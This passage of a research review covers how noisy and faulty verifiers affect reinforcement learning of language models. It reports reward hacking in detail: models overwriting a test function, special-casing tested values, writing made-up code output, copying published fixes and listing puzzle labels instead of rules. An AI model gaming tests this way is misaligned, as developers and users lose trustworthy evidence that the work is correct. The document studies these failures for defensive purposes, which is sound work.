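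Flipping the rewards of single attempts did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 86.4 with single flips, 89.1 with group flips and 90.0 with clean rewards, though the single-flip score comes from only two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected single flips to matter less.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. Reversing every reward in a group exactly reverses the advantages, so the average update is the clean one multiplied by J. Single flips change both the ranking of attempts within the group and the standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, a group flip turns eight zeros into eight ones, and the update is zero either way. Single flips at a rate of 10% produce a mixture of zeros and ones 57% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces some wrong attempts and penalizes others. These updates cancel on average,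 but each one still changes the model in a random direction.

Both kinds of flip are independent of any habit, so independence in this sense does not determine how errors cluster. Real errors seem to cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may account for some of that correlation.

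### When a delay becomes a loss

Some models tolerate far less noise than Qwen. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with 30% of questions flipped. J is 0.4 at that rate, so in theory the model should have improved slowly. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning. Unstable training could also have contributed, because Plesner and colleagues saw the same model fall from a best score of 65.8 to a final score of 50.5 on their coding problems, even with clean rewards. Group flips at 10% hardly changed its best score on those problems.

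More computing power does not necessarily make up for verifier noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* increased the number of attempts per problem, but a model trained with a noisy verifier remained less accurate than one trained with a less noisy verifier, and each increase helped less than the one before.

One possible reason for lasting gaps is the KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages a model from moving far from its starting version. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiments but analyzed it mathematically. With the penalty, bad answers no longer disappear. Their share settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J keeps that share closer to its starting value. Noise therefore lowers final accuracy, however long training lasts.

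El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, trained with such a penalty and a fixed budget. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips in that study lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. An unusual setup may explain part of the loss, since restoring a standard limit on update size recovered about 6 points.

Errors independent of the habit mostly slow learning when a capable model is trained stably without a strong KL penalty. But developers have fixed budgets, so a bad habit that declines too slowly will still be in the model they release.

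### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, but they studied a different kind of error. They started from an existing set of math problems whose answer key consisted of supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of these answers, 16.4% turned out to be unusable as noise, mostly because they were correct. Zhu and Kang removed those problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

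These errors depend on the model's habits. With such a key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts only one mistake, which the model was already prone to make. A habit of reasoning that leads to that mistake therefore has a higher false positive rate than other ways of getting the problem wrong. During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The same wrong answer also earns a reward every time the problem comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips on each pass.

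*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues that a label affects training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. If so, arbitrary wrong labels should do less harm than a model's own mistakes. But when Zhu and Kang used random integers as the answer key, the model ended up less accurate than it started, so something else must also have gone wrong in those runs.

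Human labeling errors also lowered model scores. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. People who write database queries tend to misread the same ambiguous questions, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be random.

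Zhu and Kang go too far when they call the earlier findings of robustness invalid. Their recheck undermines the experiments that used the contaminated answer key, but not Lv's, which randomly flipped rewards computed from a correct key, or those with purely random rewards, which used no key.

### Random rewards

The result hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from training with purely random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by chance. Such rewards make J zero and the acceptance ratio 1 for every habit, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

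Qwen2.5-Math often writes out a program as part of its reasoning, although it has no way to run it. *Spurious Rewards* reports that the share of solutions with this habit rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. By the odds rule, the share should have stayed near 65%, apart from random drift.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the standard limit on the size of updates. GRPO usually stops rewarding increases in a word's probability once that probability has grown by about 20% in one round. The limit is 2.4% for a word that starts at 2%, but it would be 108% for a word that starts at 90%, so it never applies to that word. Random rewards push all words up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare words. As a result, common words become more likely, and so do habits the model already favors.

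*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that this bias is too small to teach the model anything and that clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied. It attributes the gains to the model's strength, because random rewards go to fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right.

Others suspect contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems in its earlier training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that its own training problems come from sources that Qwen's developers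 do not list. But that doesn't rule out contamination with MATH-500, the set that seems to have leaked.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that none of these explanations fully covers. The experiments used newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out memorized answers, and two versions of OLMo-2, an open model. One version came from the end of general training and the other from slightly later, after training on more task-focused data had begun. Both were trained on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, so any mistakes rewarded by chance were the same for both. When the training answers came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6.

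The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but this is a misleading measure of what random rewards can do, because picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy is itself a filter based on the correct answers. The average gains are better evidence, and they suggest that random updates can bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses.

The debate is still open, but the odds rule clearly doesn't cover everything that happens in reinforcement learning. It predicts how verdicts change a habit, but the update rule and the model's existing tendencies can also change the habit, even when the verdicts carry no information. The size of this effect depends on the model. *Spurious Rewards* reports that the random and incorrect rewards that worked for Qwen often produced no gains for Llama3 or OLMo2.

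### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, there is a way to undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, do this in two ways. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − F) / J

Good traces earn r = 1 with probability T, so their corrected reward averages (T − F)/J = 1. For bad traces, the average is (F − F)/J = 0. The model therefore receives the same rewards, on average, as it would from a perfect verifier. However, the correction makes the rewards noisier, because dividing by a small J magnifies each error.

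The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, 1 − T. It weights accepted attempts by 1 − T and rejected ones by −T, so that the average update points in the right direction, though it may be smaller than the clean one. Good attempts then average T(1 − T) − (1 − T)T = 0, and bad ones average F(1 − T) − (1 − F)T = −J, so on average training penalizes bad attempts and neither rewards nor penalizes good ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that developers can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Either correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it.

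El Mansouri and colleagues derive a related correction for GRPO and estimate the error rates from a small labeled sample. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction added up to 6.7 points on math with real reward models, while the forward correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The forward correction also helped when a checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, so it can help even when errors are not fully independent.

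On the model's own mistakes, however, the forward correction brought no consistent improvement over plain GRPO, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. Both methods assume one false positive rate for all bad traces and one true positive rate for all good ones. If a habit changes those rates, the correction magnifies the verifier's bias along with its useful signal.

The backward correction can fail badly when errors depend on the habit, as they do for filter B from the earlier example. The filter's overall rates are T = 0.95 and F = 0.15, so J is 0.80, but it accepts 90% of bad traces that show the test-gaming habit. After the correction, good traces average a reward of 1, as intended. Bad traces with the habit average (0.90 − 0.15)/0.80 = 0.94, nearly as much as good traces, while other bad traces average −0.09. Using separate error rates for traces with and without the habit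 would fix this, but only for a habit that someone has already identified and audited.

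## False positives concentrated on one behavior: controlled experiments

Researchers can test the effect of false positives that favor one habit by taking a task that a program checks perfectly and adding a known fault to the checker. The model trains on the faulty verdicts, and the researchers use the correct ones to measure its actual performance. The fault only slowed learning in some of these experiments, but in others it stopped the model from improving or destroyed an ability it had before training. The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted which of these would happen.

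### Planted faults in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted 500 steps and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At every step the model made four attempts at each of 64 new questions. The verifier compared the final number with the correct one and then applied the planted fault. Afterwards the researchers gave each model 500 fresh questions, with 16 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that were right:

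| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

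Random errors mostly delayed learning, as expected from Youden's index. But when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

With both the "Certainly" and "python" faults, the verifier accepts every answer that contains the word and judges all other answers correctly, so F1 is 1 and F0 is 0. Both models learned to produce the word, but the two faults had very different consequences. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start of its answer and mostly reasoned correctly after it. Soon nearly every attempt passed, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from, and Qwen ended at 64.3%.

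With "python", the models wrote code they could not run, followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The share of questions that Qwen answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0% after.

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other variants of GRPO and a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters.

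### Conditional advantage

The two words differ in the quality of the answers that contain them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, meaning the feature that sets off the false positive. They recompute each attempt's GRPO advantage from the correct verdicts, call the result A*, and average it over the traces that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the traces that contain t

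C is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than other attempts at the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse. Suppose all questions are equally hard, a share p of the traces contain the trigger, and a share q of all traces are right. Then C is about (1 − p)(q1 − q0) / √(q(1 − q)). It therefore doesn't depend on the verifier's errors, and it has the same sign as q1 − q0, the difference in true quality behind the merit term in the odds rule.

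To test whether C predicts the outcome, the researchers planted false positives on three-word phrases. They sampled 10,240 answers from OLMo before training and listed the phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Then they trained one model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive C, and one for each of about 30 phrases drawn at random from the 119 with a negative C. Four of these runs show the range of results:

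| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive C generally led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. They spread along with correct reasoning until the verifier passed nearly every response. Phrases with a negative C led to a collapse if they were common at the start. With "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions over and over and never reached an answer. Rare phrases with a negative C disappeared during training, so the model learned almost as if the verifier had no fault.

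Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula, and a simple product doesn't fit the four runs. The product is negative for "let me verify" and positive for "to the result", yet "to the result" did far more damage.

The odds rule doesn't fully explain the result either. The verifier accepts every trace with the trigger, so A1 is 1, and it accepts only right answers among the rest, so A0 equals q0. The acceptance ratio is R = 1/q0, or 5 if a fifth of the other traces are right. By this rule every trigger should spread at first, but "let me verify" vanished. Crowding out in GRPO may be the reason, because right answers without the phrase earned the same reward and were more common at the start. With R at 5, a hard filter with exact copying would raise the phrase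 from 5.9% of traces to about 24% in one round, but these experiments used only reinforcement learning.

The phrase experiments covered a narrower range of frequencies than "common" and "rare" suggest. Even the rarest phrase appeared in one trace in 20, which would be a high rate for most kinds of test-gaming. Each phrase had only one training run, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before their planned 300 steps. The closest test of a very rare habit used an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the verifier had no fault.

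### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" fault less reliable. When the verifier accepted 80% of wrong answers containing the word, training was much slower, but the total collapse did not occur. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the verifier accepted 50%, the models did not exploit the fault and learned almost as quickly as with correct verdicts.

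Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on the correct verdicts, so it doesn't change when the fault occurs less often. The acceptance rates explain the result better. If answers with made-up code are almost never right, their acceptance rate A1 is roughly F1, while the rate for other answers, A0, is still q0. With F1 at 0.5, answers with made-up code are accepted more often only until half of the other answers are right. With F1 at 0.8, they are accepted more often until 80% of the others are right, which fits a run that declines and then recovers. With F1 at 1, the other answers can never be accepted more often.

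This matters for software tests, which usually give the same result each time they run on the same program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once will pass it on every attempt.

A trigger can also be unreliable because the model has trouble producing it. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs, the false positive rate stayed below 30% and the fault only delayed learning. The fault did more harm when the range was wide or lay near 300, the average length answers reached anyway when the verdicts were correct.

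### Fewer errors, more harm

The verifier that accepted nearly right answers produced a plateau. Its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, after which the model had little left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start because it accepted only some of the same wrong answers, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

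The difference probably arises because a verifier that tolerates only overestimates puts the right answer at the edge of the accepted range. A model whose estimates center on the right answer then fails whenever one comes out slightly low, so it can pass more often by habitually overestimating. When the verifier tolerates small errors in both directions, the right answer is in the middle of the range. Estimates centered there usually pass even when they are slightly off, so the verifier's errors don't reward overestimating.

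### False negatives that a model can avoid

False negatives were much less harmful, even at high rates. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate was close to 1 at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Once their answers started to pass, both models improved at arithmetic, though later than they would have with correct verdicts.

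The model can avoid rejection only if it can change whatever causes the rejection. If a verifier rejects every answer to one type of question, the model has nothing to learn from on those questions.

Faults can also interact. When the verifier rejected English responses and accepted responses containing "Certainly", with rejection taking priority, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the word and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination.

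### Alternating with a correct verifier

Egashira and colleagues limited the damage by replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct verifier on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required a correct verifier on every second step.

In most cases the trigger remained, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1. The models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which passed both verifiers. From then on the faulty verifier accepted everything and had no effect, so the models learned only from the steps with correct verdicts. They became accurate but kept the habit, which is a bad outcome if the habit does harm other than reducing accuracy.

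### Planted faults in other tasks

Arithmetic gives a model little opportunity to show the kinds of habit that appear in longer answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge model to grade answers to health questions and instruction-following tests. They deliberately made the judge faulty by adding a bonus to its score when an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise, phrases of blessing, certain words or a set format. They trained a small Qwen model eight times, once for each combination of four features and two sets of tasks.

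In six of the runs, the model took up the feature while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. It began exploiting the bonus sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds of seeing the feature in good answers divided by its odds in the rest. The run with a ratio of 1.02 began exploiting the bonus at step 68, and the one with a ratio of 0.53 at step 478. Within each set of tasks, a higher ratio always went with earlier exploitation, but each set had only three such runs. In the other two runs, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced those features on its own.

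Features that were associated with worse answers still spread eventually, whereas "let me verify" did not. The form of the reward could explain the difference. In the arithmetic experiments, the trigger did not raise the score of a right answer, but Wang's bonus raised the scores of good and bad answers alike. A good answer with self-praise therefore scored higher than an equally good one without it, and this advantage did not shrink as the model improved.

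A verifier can favor a habit even if none of its rules mention it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which features of the request had mattered. One faulty verifier checked only whether the features in the explanation were enough to determine the decision, so it never penalized a model for adding irrelevant ones. In two runs, the models ended up listing an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features, and a typical explanation from late in training cited eight when three had mattered. The faulty verifier scored the explanations at 0.940 out of 1, but their true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with exact verdicts raised the true score to 0.871. The faulty verifier also did harm in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied too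 much to predict.

### A wrong answer that works on many tasks

In all of these experiments, the trigger worked on every question. Real false positives are often more limited, since a wrong program may pass the tests for one task and fail the tests for all others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this difference in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

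The task was to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 questions, and an answer could be any of the 100 strings from "00" to "99". For each question, the verifier accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. All 64 questions shared the same planted answer in one condition, each question had its own in another, and the remaining conditions fell in between. In every condition the verifier accepted one of the 99 wrong answers to each question, so a standard audit would find the same error rate in all of them.

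The model was a two-layer network with about 100,000 parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it on a mixture of right answers, random answers and the planted answers, which made up 3% of the mixture. After this training, it answered correctly 44.1% of the time. They tracked the hack share, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the questions. This share started at 0.128.

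### The baseline: accepted answers keep their odds

In theory, reinforcement learning need not change the hack share at all. Suppose training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward. All accepted answers have a reward of 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and their odds relative to one another stay the same.

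For example, suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.40, the planted answer with probability 0.05 and rejected answers with probability 0.55. If e^(1/β) is 10, the probabilities after training are about 0.79, 0.10 and 0.11. The model now gives the planted answer about twice as often, but the hack share hasn't changed, because the planted answer is still one ninth of all accepted answers. The planted answer therefore counts as amplified under the odds rule, but not under the stricter test of Li and colleagues, who use "amplify" for a rise in the hack share.

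### How questions influence one another

Actual training differs from this baseline because a model uses the same parameters for every question. An update that makes "00" more likely as the answer to one question can also make it more likely as the answer to others.

Suppose the verifier accepts a share V of the model's answers to every question. If the planted answer comes up on a question where the verifier accepts it, its reward is 1 − V above average, and the update pushes it up. On a question where the verifier rejects it, its reward is V below average, and the update pushes it down. Each push has a weight w, equal to the probability that the model gives this answer to that question, multiplied by a measure of how far an update on one question carries over to the other. Adding up the pushes gives

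net push = W × (s − V)

where W is the sum of all the weights and s is the share of that sum from questions on which the verifier accepts the answer. The planted answer becomes more likely if s is greater than V.

In a simplified case, the model gives "00" equally often on all 64 questions, all updates carry over equally and V is 0.5. If the verifier accepts "00" on 16 questions, the pushes add up to 16 × 0.5 − 48 × 0.5 = −16, so the answer becomes rarer. If it accepts "00" on 48 questions, the total is +16 and the answer becomes more common. Once the model improves and V reaches 0.8, the same 48 questions give 48 × 0.2 − 16 × 0.8 = −3.2. A wrong answer can therefore become more common early in training and rarer later. If the verifier accepts it on every question (s = 1), the total never turns negative.

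When all updates carry over equally, s equals A1, the share of planted-answer traces that the verifier accepts, and V is the overall acceptance rate. A1 exceeds V exactly when it exceeds A0. So the formula amounts to the odds rule applied to all the tasks pooled together, with extra weight for tasks that the model handles in similar ways.

It covers only one of the ways questions influence each other. When Li and colleagues compared it with the exact calculation, it gave the right direction for 70% of individual questions and 93% of averages over questions. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the ones it includes.

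In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a more general condition for a rise in the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It adds two terms. The first is positive if the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor accepted wrong answers over right ones. The second reflects how much accepted wrong answers contribute to each update. It is never negative and grows with their share, so a habit that has begun to spread can speed up its own growth. The condition applies to a single moment in training and assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer.

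### One question or all of them

When each question had its own planted wrong answer, the hack share after training was 0.025 and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one planted wrong answer, the hack share was 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0%. Training thus almost eliminated wrong answers that worked on only one question, but not the one that worked on all of them.

Whether the shared answer actually gained ground is less clear from these figures. The ten runs behind the 0.160 ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, and without the highest one their average would be about 0.11, slightly below the starting point. The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. These are the average changes in the hack share with Adam, a standard training algorithm:

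| Learning rate | A different planted answer for each question | One planted answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The main results use a rate of 0.001, the smallest that brought the verifier's reward to within 0.001 of its best value. At 0.003, the shared answer spread in all ten runs, while separate answers still declined. With the shared answer, runs at 0.001, 0.003 and the largest rate all earned nearly perfect rewards, so a developer who saw only the reward would have no reason to avoid the more harmful settings. At every rate in the table, the hack share ended higher with a shared answer than with separate ones.

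A control experiment confirmed that shared parameters were responsible. Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network and trained each copy on that question alone. The number of questions with the same planted answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 questions had the same planted answer, the hack share fell by 0.090.

Whether training amplifies a mistake also depends on where the model already makes it. In the main experiment, the first stage of training had concentrated each planted answer on the questions where the verifier would later accept it. Li and colleagues also built starting models that gave one wrong answer about equally often on every question, then varied only which questions the verifier accepted it on. Training suppressed this answer even when the verifier accepted it on half of the questions, because the model kept giving it on the other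 half and losing reward there.

A strong KL penalty brings the model back toward the baseline, whether training had improved it or made it worse. With separate planted answers, a penalty of 0.3 kept the hack share from falling and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Two patches of equal size

These results matter for deciding which verifier errors to fix first. Li and colleagues gave a model two planted answers for each question, one shared by all 64 questions and one specific to that question. They then compared a verifier patch that removed the shared answer with one that removed all the specific answers. Each patch eliminated 64 false positives, so the two would score the same in an audit that only counted errors.

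At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the specific ones removed. At 0.003, the gap grew from 8 points to 38, with a standard error of 9. The verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or higher in all these conditions, so it did not reveal the difference.

The 38-point gap is partly due to this setup's unusual sensitivity. Models with separate parameters for each question also showed a 6-point gap, because the starting model did not give the two kinds of planted answer equally often. Subtracting that gap leaves about 32 points for shared parameters at the higher learning rate but only 2 at the lower one, which is within the margin of error.

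### From planted answers to real habits

In the multiplication task, a shared error is the same two digits every time, whereas a coding agent that special-cases tests writes different code for each task, and an update from one case may or may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues describe how to measure this transfer from a language model's gradients but have not yet done so. Their model also learned the planted answers from examples before reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how a model would discover a hack by itself.

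Experiments with planted faults can't show how often real verifiers have such faults. Egashira and colleagues point out that a real verifier may have several interacting weaknesses, and that its errors may depend on the question as well as the answer. The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

Still, the difference between shared and separate errors may help explain why studies of more realistic hacks have had different results. If a model can overwrite the test file, the same trick works on every task. Weak tests usually let through different wrong programs on different tasks, and in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* such false positives did not become more common during training. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the errors in those studies were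 shared across tasks.

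## Tests and automated judges that accept hacks

Verifiers in everyday use have faults that nobody introduced on purpose. Audits show how often these verifiers accept incorrect work, and training experiments show which of their errors a model learns to exploit.

### How a wrong program passes

Many wrong programs pass because the tests check too little. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems, are wrong. One of its examples asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow, and becomes too slow only on a long chain, which random test generation almost never produces.

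A program can also pass tests by containing the expected outputs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to cheat on software tasks. One patch that passed was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked them up in a table of the 16 tested ones. Similar code appeared in traces that developers had already used for training. One patch special-cased the exact value that a test checked, and another detected the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers.

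If the model's code runs in the same environment as the checker, the model may be able to alter the checker. Telling it not to is weak protection. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to real software, replaced an instruction not to edit the tests with a verifier that undoes such edits before it runs. It also cut off network access, because a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The copied code was correct, so accepting it was an error only if the designers wanted the model to work out the repair itself.

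### Audits of tests in use

Rajan tested how many tasks accept a wrong patch by giving an attacking model a bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix. The model had to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. The shortest patch that passes is often the real fix, so Rajan ran each passing patch and the real fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs and counted a task as hackable only if their results differed on at least one.

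With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%, or 32.0% if the attacker did not see part of the real fix. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The first version of the audit reported 28.6%, close to the figure that Gupta and Joshi cite, but three of the tasks it counted as hackable turned out to pass only with the real fix. The 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

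An attack shows what the tests allow, but most traces come from models that were trying to do the task. Rajan also checked three public sets of traces that had passed their tests:

| Set of passing traces | Traces checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Language models made the final judgments, and no person labeled any of these traces. Two different reviewing models both flagged 6.4% of the SWE-smith traces, and 10.5% were flagged by at least one of them.

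These percentages are shares of accepted traces, not false positive rates, and they don't show whether the errors favor a habit. None of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces needed a trick to pass. Seven were incomplete or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the bug could pass.

Adding tests doesn't always help. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known hacks, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result rejected the real fix, so using them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Careful repair by people also leaves gaps. An automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks in the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, and engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks. Afterwards, Rajan's attacker had two tries at each of 100 sampled tasks and got a wrong patch through on 23 of them.

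### A trick that works on every task

One test bed with a single loophole shows how fast a repeatable hack can spread. Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming. The loophole was that the checker called a testing function that the model's code could replace. The prompt mentioned the function but not that it could be replaced.

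Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its attempts. It began to exploit the loophole regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because the model had replaced the function. In another 14%, it replaced the function but also solved the problem. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

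Going from 0.09% to 93% multiplies the odds of the habit by about 15,000, which is nearly 14 doublings. This hack began in only about one trace in 1,100, so rarity alone does not stop a habit from spreading. In the experiments with planted triggers, a harmful phrase that was much more common, at 5.9% of traces, disappeared during training.

The difficulty of the problems probably helped reinforce the hack. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. If 15 fail and the other replaces the tests, only the hack is rewarded, and GRPO gives it a weight of +3.9 and each failure a weight of about −0.3. On an easy problem where the other 15 attempts are correct, all 16 earn the same reward, so the hack gets a weight of zero.

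In some runs, answers that both replaced the function and solved the problem became rarer toward the end, while hacks that didn't solve it kept increasing. Once replacing the function guarantees a pass, correct and incorrect code earn the same reward, so the reward no longer helps the model keep its ability to solve the problem.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the tests checked too little.

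The variety of exploits may explain the difference. A model can repeat a single trick when there is one loophole, but when there are 26, a trick that works on one problem will often fail on the next, and only a general tendency to look for loopholes would work everywhere. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't easily acquire that tendency. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, could both find about 35% of the exploits of 13 other kinds when the prompt asked for them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them and Qwen3 used less than 5%. So how far a hack generalizes depends on the model as well as the verifier.

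### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

A model can exploit a verifier without altering it or finding a bug in it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains, including which ones go east. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the output assigns the right direction to each train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains.

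This shortcut works on every puzzle. To detect it, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and check the same output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the larger GPT-5 used it four times in the whole set. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. Selection would produce this pattern if honest attempts at hard puzzles seldom passed during training, because a low A0 raises the shortcut's acceptance ratio.

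Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers, since none of the models without that kind of training used the shortcut. The comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two versions of Olmo 3, an open model trained this way, never used the shortcut. However, Olmo 3.1, a later version with more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

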